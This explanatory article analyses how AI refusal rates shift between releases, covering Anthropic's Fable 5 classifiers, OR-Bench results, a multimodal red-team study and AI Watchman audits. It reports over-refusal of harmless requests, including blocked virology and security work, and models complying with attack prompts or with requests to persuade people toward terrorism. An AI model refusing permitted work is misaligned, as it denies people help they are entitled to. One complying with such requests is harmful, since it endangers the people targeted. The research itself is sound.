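Anthropic's earlier filters caused far fewer false refusals because they targeted a narrow set of weapons-related requests. Anthropic modelled Fable 5's cybersecurity filter on its Constitutional Classifiers method. Its 2025 paper on that method reported that the earlier filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on real user traffic. The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

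The first figure is an increase over an unfiltered model and the second is a rate, so they aren't quite comparable. Still, the target stayed broadly the same, and Understanding AI reports that the newer system also catches harmful prompts more reliably at a much lower cost. The improvement seems to come from better detection, with little or no contribution from looser rules.

Neither figure is a good measure of a biologist's experience. Most real traffic has nothing to do with weapons or pathogens, so a filter could block a large share of harmless virology questions and still block only a tiny share of traffic overall. The small outside test of Fable 5 was biased the other way, because half of its questions were about biology, chemistry or medicine.

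### Looser cybersecurity rules in Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, kept Fable 5's biology safeguards but changed the cybersecurity ones. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because people are now allowed to use the model to find software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic allows this only when the user has the source code. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which software normally reaches users, because attackers are more likely to work without the source. Some legitimate researchers also work without it, and Anthropic intentionally blocks their requests too. The 60% therefore reflects both a rule change and any improvement in detection, and Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributed.

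Unlike the biology announcement, Fable 5.1's system card reports on missed harm. The classifiers flagged every example in Anthropic's set of harmful cybersecurity requests. This is reassuring about blatant misuse, but if the set follows the new rules, newly permitted requests wouldn't count as misses. A perfect score also can't show whether one good filter is slightly better than another.

Anthropic also tested ordinary defensive work. It sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as those fixing a known flaw. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's had, but more than the safeguards of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, which are less capable at hacking. If refusals depended mainly on how well a model understands requests, we would expect the most capable model to have the fewest.

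### Why a more capable model can get stricter rules

The reason is that a mistake becomes more costly as the model's abilities grow. Suppose that blocking a harmless request has a cost B and answering a harmful one does damage D. If p is the chance that a request is harmful, blocking makes sense when

p × D > (1 − p) × B

or, rearranged, when p > B / (B + D). With B = 1 and D = 99, the developer should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a stronger model could do ten times as much damage, the limit drops to about 0.1%, and many more harmless requests end up on the wrong side of it. Better discrimination can make up for this, but only if it improves fast enough.

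A fallback also lowers the limit, because a mistaken block does less harm. A student whose giraffe question goes to Opus 4.8 probably still gets a good answer. Anthropic could therefore justify a much broader filter than if every block had meant a refusal. The fallback is little help to researchers who need Fable 5's extra ability.

The actual risk is much harder to estimate than D in the formula, but Anthropic describes its reasoning in roughly these terms. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, though much less clearly than earlier models. But it thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on such weapons, so it added the new biology classifiers to Fable 5.

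Anthropic reports that one of its tests used a harmless stand-in, a plan to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Six biologists each worked with an expert in language models and had access to Mythos 5. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Six teams are too few to establish much, but the result suggests why Anthropic worried that the model could replace scarce expertise.

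The jump in hacking ability was easier to measure. Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a set of Firefox flaws, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The answer to the same exploit request is therefore far more dangerous when it comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic says it chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because of the model's increased cyber capabilities.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, though OpenAI claims that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests overall than its predecessors. Greater capability may have helped Astra recognise harmless requests on most subjects while giving OpenAI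 a reason to make it refuse more of them in cybersecurity.

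## Outside audits of successive releases

Most of the before-and-after figures for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra come from the companies that sell them. Outside researchers can check these figures by giving the same prompts to older and newer models. If they test harmful prompts as well as harmless ones, they can also estimate whether a newer model is better at telling the two apart or has a looser threshold.

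OR-Bench was an early large test of this kind. Cui and colleagues found a strong correlation between refusals of toxic and harmless prompts, and concluded that most models simply gain safety by refusing more harmless prompts. Their results for successive versions of the same model are more useful for seeing how a model changed, which a correlation across developers can't show.

### Three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo

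OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, several times under the same name. The table shows three dated versions. "Ordinary" means the full set of 80,000 harmless prompts, and "hard" means the subset of about 1,000. The last two columns give the threshold model's results for the hard prompts.

| Version | Ordinary prompts refused | Hard prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered | Discrimination (d) | Threshold (c) |
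|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 34.7% | 57.4% | 5.3% | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 38.4% | 7.9% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| January 2024 | 0.9% | 12.7% | 37.9% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Between the first version and the last, the model's ability to tell harmless prompts from toxic ones didn't change on the hard prompts, but its threshold for refusing became much looser. The last version refused far fewer harmless prompts and answered seven times as many toxic ones, as expected from a looser threshold.

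An experiment with system prompts supports this. When Cui and colleagues instructed the January 2024 version to be both helpful and safe, it refused about 35% more of the toxic prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. If these are percentage points, as seems likely, the model refused about 68% of the hard harmless prompts and answered 3% of the toxic ones. Its discrimination was still about 1.4. The instruction more than reversed the change since March 2023 without retraining.

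However, the two updates look different on ordinary prompts. Between March and June 2023, refusals of these prompts fell from 34.7% to 2.4%, while toxic answers rose by less than three percentage points. The model's discrimination between harmful and harmless prompts therefore improved, from about 2.0 to 3.4. Almost all of the rise in toxic answers came from sexual prompts, where the share answered went from 5.1% to 26.6%. Refusals of harmless sexual prompts nearly disappeared at the same time, so OpenAI may have relaxed its rules on that subject while improving the model's training more generally.

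The second update had a much worse tradeoff. It reduced refusals of ordinary prompts by only 1.5 points, which most users would hardly have noticed, while toxic answers rose by 30 points.

GPT-4 Turbo, released a few months later, refused the same share of the hard prompts as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo (12.7%) but answered only 3.5% of the toxic ones. Its discrimination between the two was about twice as high. OpenAI could therefore have kept the low refusal rate without the loss of safety, at least with a more capable and differently trained model.

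### Claude and Llama on the same prompts

The results for Claude complicate the earlier comparison of its three sizes. On XSTest, Haiku and Sonnet had hardly improved on Claude 2.1, and only Opus refused much less. On the ordinary OR-Bench prompts, all three improved:

| | Ordinary prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.9% | 0.3% |
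| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 1.9% |

If Haiku and Sonnet again stand in for an old model with new training and new rules, those shared changes account for about 32 of the 44 points, and the larger model for about 12. On XSTest, the same reasoning attributed nearly all of the improvement to the larger model. The answer therefore depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used. XSTest relies on wordplay, which Opus may have been unusually good at, while OR-Bench has more requests close to real misconduct.

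Part of Opus's remaining lead may also come from a looser threshold. Opus refused 1.8% of harmless sexual prompts and answered 11.4% of toxic ones, while Haiku refused 14.6% and answered none. By the threshold model, Opus was no better than Haiku at telling toxic prompts from ordinary ones (3.4 against 3.6), although Haiku's figure rests on only two answered toxic prompts.

In small Llama models, the drop in refusals seems to come mostly from a looser threshold. Between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of the hard prompts fell from 87.4% to 31.0%, but the share of toxic prompts answered rose from 0.4% to 9.0%. Discrimination between the two kinds of prompts improved only from about 1.5 to 1.8.

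But a model can answer a toxic prompt without saying anything harmful. For OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 sort replies into answers and refusals, counting any direct attempt to respond as an answer. The later audit of 21 open models judged whether the answers were harmful, and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to only 0.46% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between their results is only approximate. Still, OR-Bench's original scoring probably makes newer models look more permissive than they are, especially if they have learned to give safe partial answers.

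### When flat refusals disappear

A later study, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), avoids this problem by having people rate how harmful each reply is. Experienced testers wrote 363 pairs of attack prompts, each pair with a text-only version and a version with an image. The prompts covered illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. In many, the testers asked the model to play a role, and in some they forbade it to refuse. The study used these prompts on four models that accept images as well as text, and then on their successors.

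Seventeen people rated the first set of replies and twelve rated the second, without knowing which model had written them. They used a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful", and marked generic refusals such as "I can't help with that" separately. The study has 82,256 ratings in all. These shares come from its counts:

| | Flat refusals | Any harm | Very or extremely harmful |
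|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 19.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 26.6% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 12.9% | 10.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 19.1% | 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.1% | 62.4% | 37.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.8% | 54.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 31.1% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen Omni | 40.0% | 33.9% | 18.2% |

Most of these prompts deserved a refusal or a very careful answer, so the fall in refusals from 62.8% to 0.4% does not show a fall in over-refusal. The result is still useful because the ratings show what replaced the refusals. For GPT-5, this was mostly harmless engagement, which rose from 17.9% to 73.0% of ratings. Mild harm also rose, from 4.0% to 13.9%, but the share of very or extremely harmful ratings fell by about two fifths. A looser threshold alone should have raised serious harm too, so the pattern fits OpenAI's move from flat refusals to safe completions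 much better.

Ratings of any harm fell from 30% for GPT-4o to 26% for GPT-5 on text-only prompts, but rose from 9% to 27% on prompts with images. GPT-4o had flatly refused most of the image prompts, and OpenAI's own tests found that it also refused about half of harmless requests that combined text and images. Its low harm rate on images therefore came largely from how often it refused.

Claude's results look more like the effect of a looser threshold. Flat refusals fell, while ratings of any harm nearly doubled and ratings of serious harm rose slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still the least harmful of the four newer models. Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm scores to frequent refusals, but their own counts don't support this. GPT-4o flatly refused almost five times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.5 and was still rated harmful more often.

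Qwen became somewhat more cautious, with more refusals and less harm. Mistral's Pixtral models rarely refused in either generation, but harm still fell, evidently because the newer model was better at answering these attacks harmlessly. It remained by far the most harmful of the newer models.

The rise in mild harm is the least reliable of these results. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between raters was 0.94 for GPT-4o's replies but only 0.28 for GPT-5's. Almost anyone can recognise a flat refusal, but partial answers are harder to agree on. Across the study, most disagreements were by one step on the scale, often between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful. The second group of raters might also have been stricter, although a generally stricter group should have given Pixtral and Qwen worse scores too.

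Some prompts also involve disputed rules. In one sample, a user asks for help turning a meme with inflated claims about Elon Musk into a paragraph that would persuade a friend to support Donald Trump. Since February 2025, OpenAI's rules have let its models argue most positions on request. A rater who finds the paragraph mildly harmful may be recording a deliberate rule change by OpenAI.

### Persuasion on extreme topics

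The research organisation FAR.AI tests whether models will try to persuade someone of a harmful idea, such as joining a terrorist group. In its first test, in August 2025, even the most cautious model tried in roughly a quarter of clearly harmful cases. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted the task. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same topics. When the researchers removed two sentences that framed the task as research and urged the model to try its hardest, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time.

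The test measures only harmful compliance, so it can't show whether any of these models refused fewer harmless requests. It does provide some evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't simply become more permissive about everything. The results on terrorism recruitment are limited evidence, because no plausible relaxation of the rules would allow it. The results on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control of AI are more informative, because a developer might reasonably choose either to allow or to refuse those requests. The new GPT and Claude models refused 15% to 20% of them, up from almost none, so they became stricter at least on these subjects.

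Gemini 3 Pro was the most capable Gemini model in the comparison, so its result shows that more capable models don't automatically handle harmful requests better. But its compliance rate depended heavily on how much it reasoned. It attempted persuasion about 90% of the time at the low reasoning setting and about 25% at the high setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 35%, so whether Google's newer model did worse depends on the setting. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero however much they reasoned.

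Gemini's results also varied between releases without a steady trend. Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with almost everything, but Gemini 3 Flash complied less often than the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing only two Gemini releases could therefore have suggested either progress or decline.

### AI Watchman and unannounced changes

Most audits compare a few releases, so they miss changes that a company makes in between. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman to look for these changes. It covers 421 social issues, mostly taken from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Another 20 are subjects that China censors heavily.

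The researchers matched the issues to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and used a fixed version of each page so later edits couldn't affect the results. Every two weeks, AI Watchman prompts each model to repeat the text of every page and searches the replies for refusal phrases and error codes. In 2025 it monitored GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model, along with OpenAI's separate moderation filter.

GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Dai and colleagues take this to confirm OpenAI's account that GPT-5 refuses less often. However, about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. If these shares apply to the average rates, GPT-4.1 refused about 1.2% of requests for other reasons and GPT-5 refused about 1.1%.

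Length may not always have been the real reason for a refusal. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, citing its length, but by early September 2025 the researchers had recorded more than 380 cases in which it repeated a longer page. GPT-5's measured refusal rate may be too low because AI Watchman doesn't count replies that quietly alter or summarise the text without openly refusing. The overall fall in refusals is therefore weak evidence of either better judgement or looser rules.

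AI Watchman is more informative about sudden changes within one model. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from 0% to 20% because it began refusing "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1's rate on abortion reached 30% shortly afterwards. OpenAI had not announced either change.

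A model's replies vary by chance, so the researchers repeated some of the requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times but hadn't refused it in the regular checks, so a single request can evidently miss a refusal that happens most of the time. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased, but they repeated the requests only after the rise, so they had no equally precise earlier figure.

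The auditors suggest that the war in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion pills might have influenced OpenAI, but acknowledge that this is speculation. A new filter or a routine update to the model could have had the same effect. Refusals went up in both cases, so if OpenAI did change its policy, not all unannounced changes make models more permissive.

### Limits of testing from outside

The researchers in these studies couldn't see the policy each model was following. When GPT-5 refused the page on medical abortion, it cited detailed instructions and dosages as the reason. The refusal was correct under OpenAI's rules if they forbade those details; otherwise it was an over-refusal. Ford and colleagues also point out that researchers using an API can't see how a model was trained or what filters surround it. GPT-5 sometimes returned an undocumented error code for blocked content, which suggests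 a filter but doesn't reveal its rules.

Developers may also add public test prompts to a model's training data, either deliberately or along with other web pages. The model could then learn to answer those prompts without getting better at similar ones. By 2024, Llama 3 70B answered nearly all 250 safe prompts in XSTest, and Cui and colleagues concluded that the test had become too simple. Either better understanding or training on XSTest, or on something very like it, could explain that result. Cui and colleagues planned to keep updating OR-Bench to reduce this problem. A better check would compare a model's results on the published prompts and on new ones written by the same method. A much lower refusal rate on the published set would suggest that the model had learned those particular prompts.

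Hosted models can change during a study or disappear before anyone can repeat it. Kowal and colleagues found that Google had replaced the model behind Gemini 2.5 Pro several times within a year and that some versions were no longer available. Refusal rates can also differ widely between dated versions of the same model. In OR-Bench, the original GPT-4o refused 6.7% of the hard harmless prompts, while its August 2024 version refused 13.0%. The share of toxic prompts answered hardly changed, going from 15.1% to 14.0%. A researcher who recorded only the name "GPT-4o" could have reported either figure as the model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts.

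Open models avoid this last problem because anyone can keep the weights. For hosted models, outsiders need to save the replies, record the exact version and settings, and run harmless and harmful prompts at the same time. The newest models in these four studies date from late 2025, so readers can't use the studies to check the companies' claims about Fable 5 or Astra.
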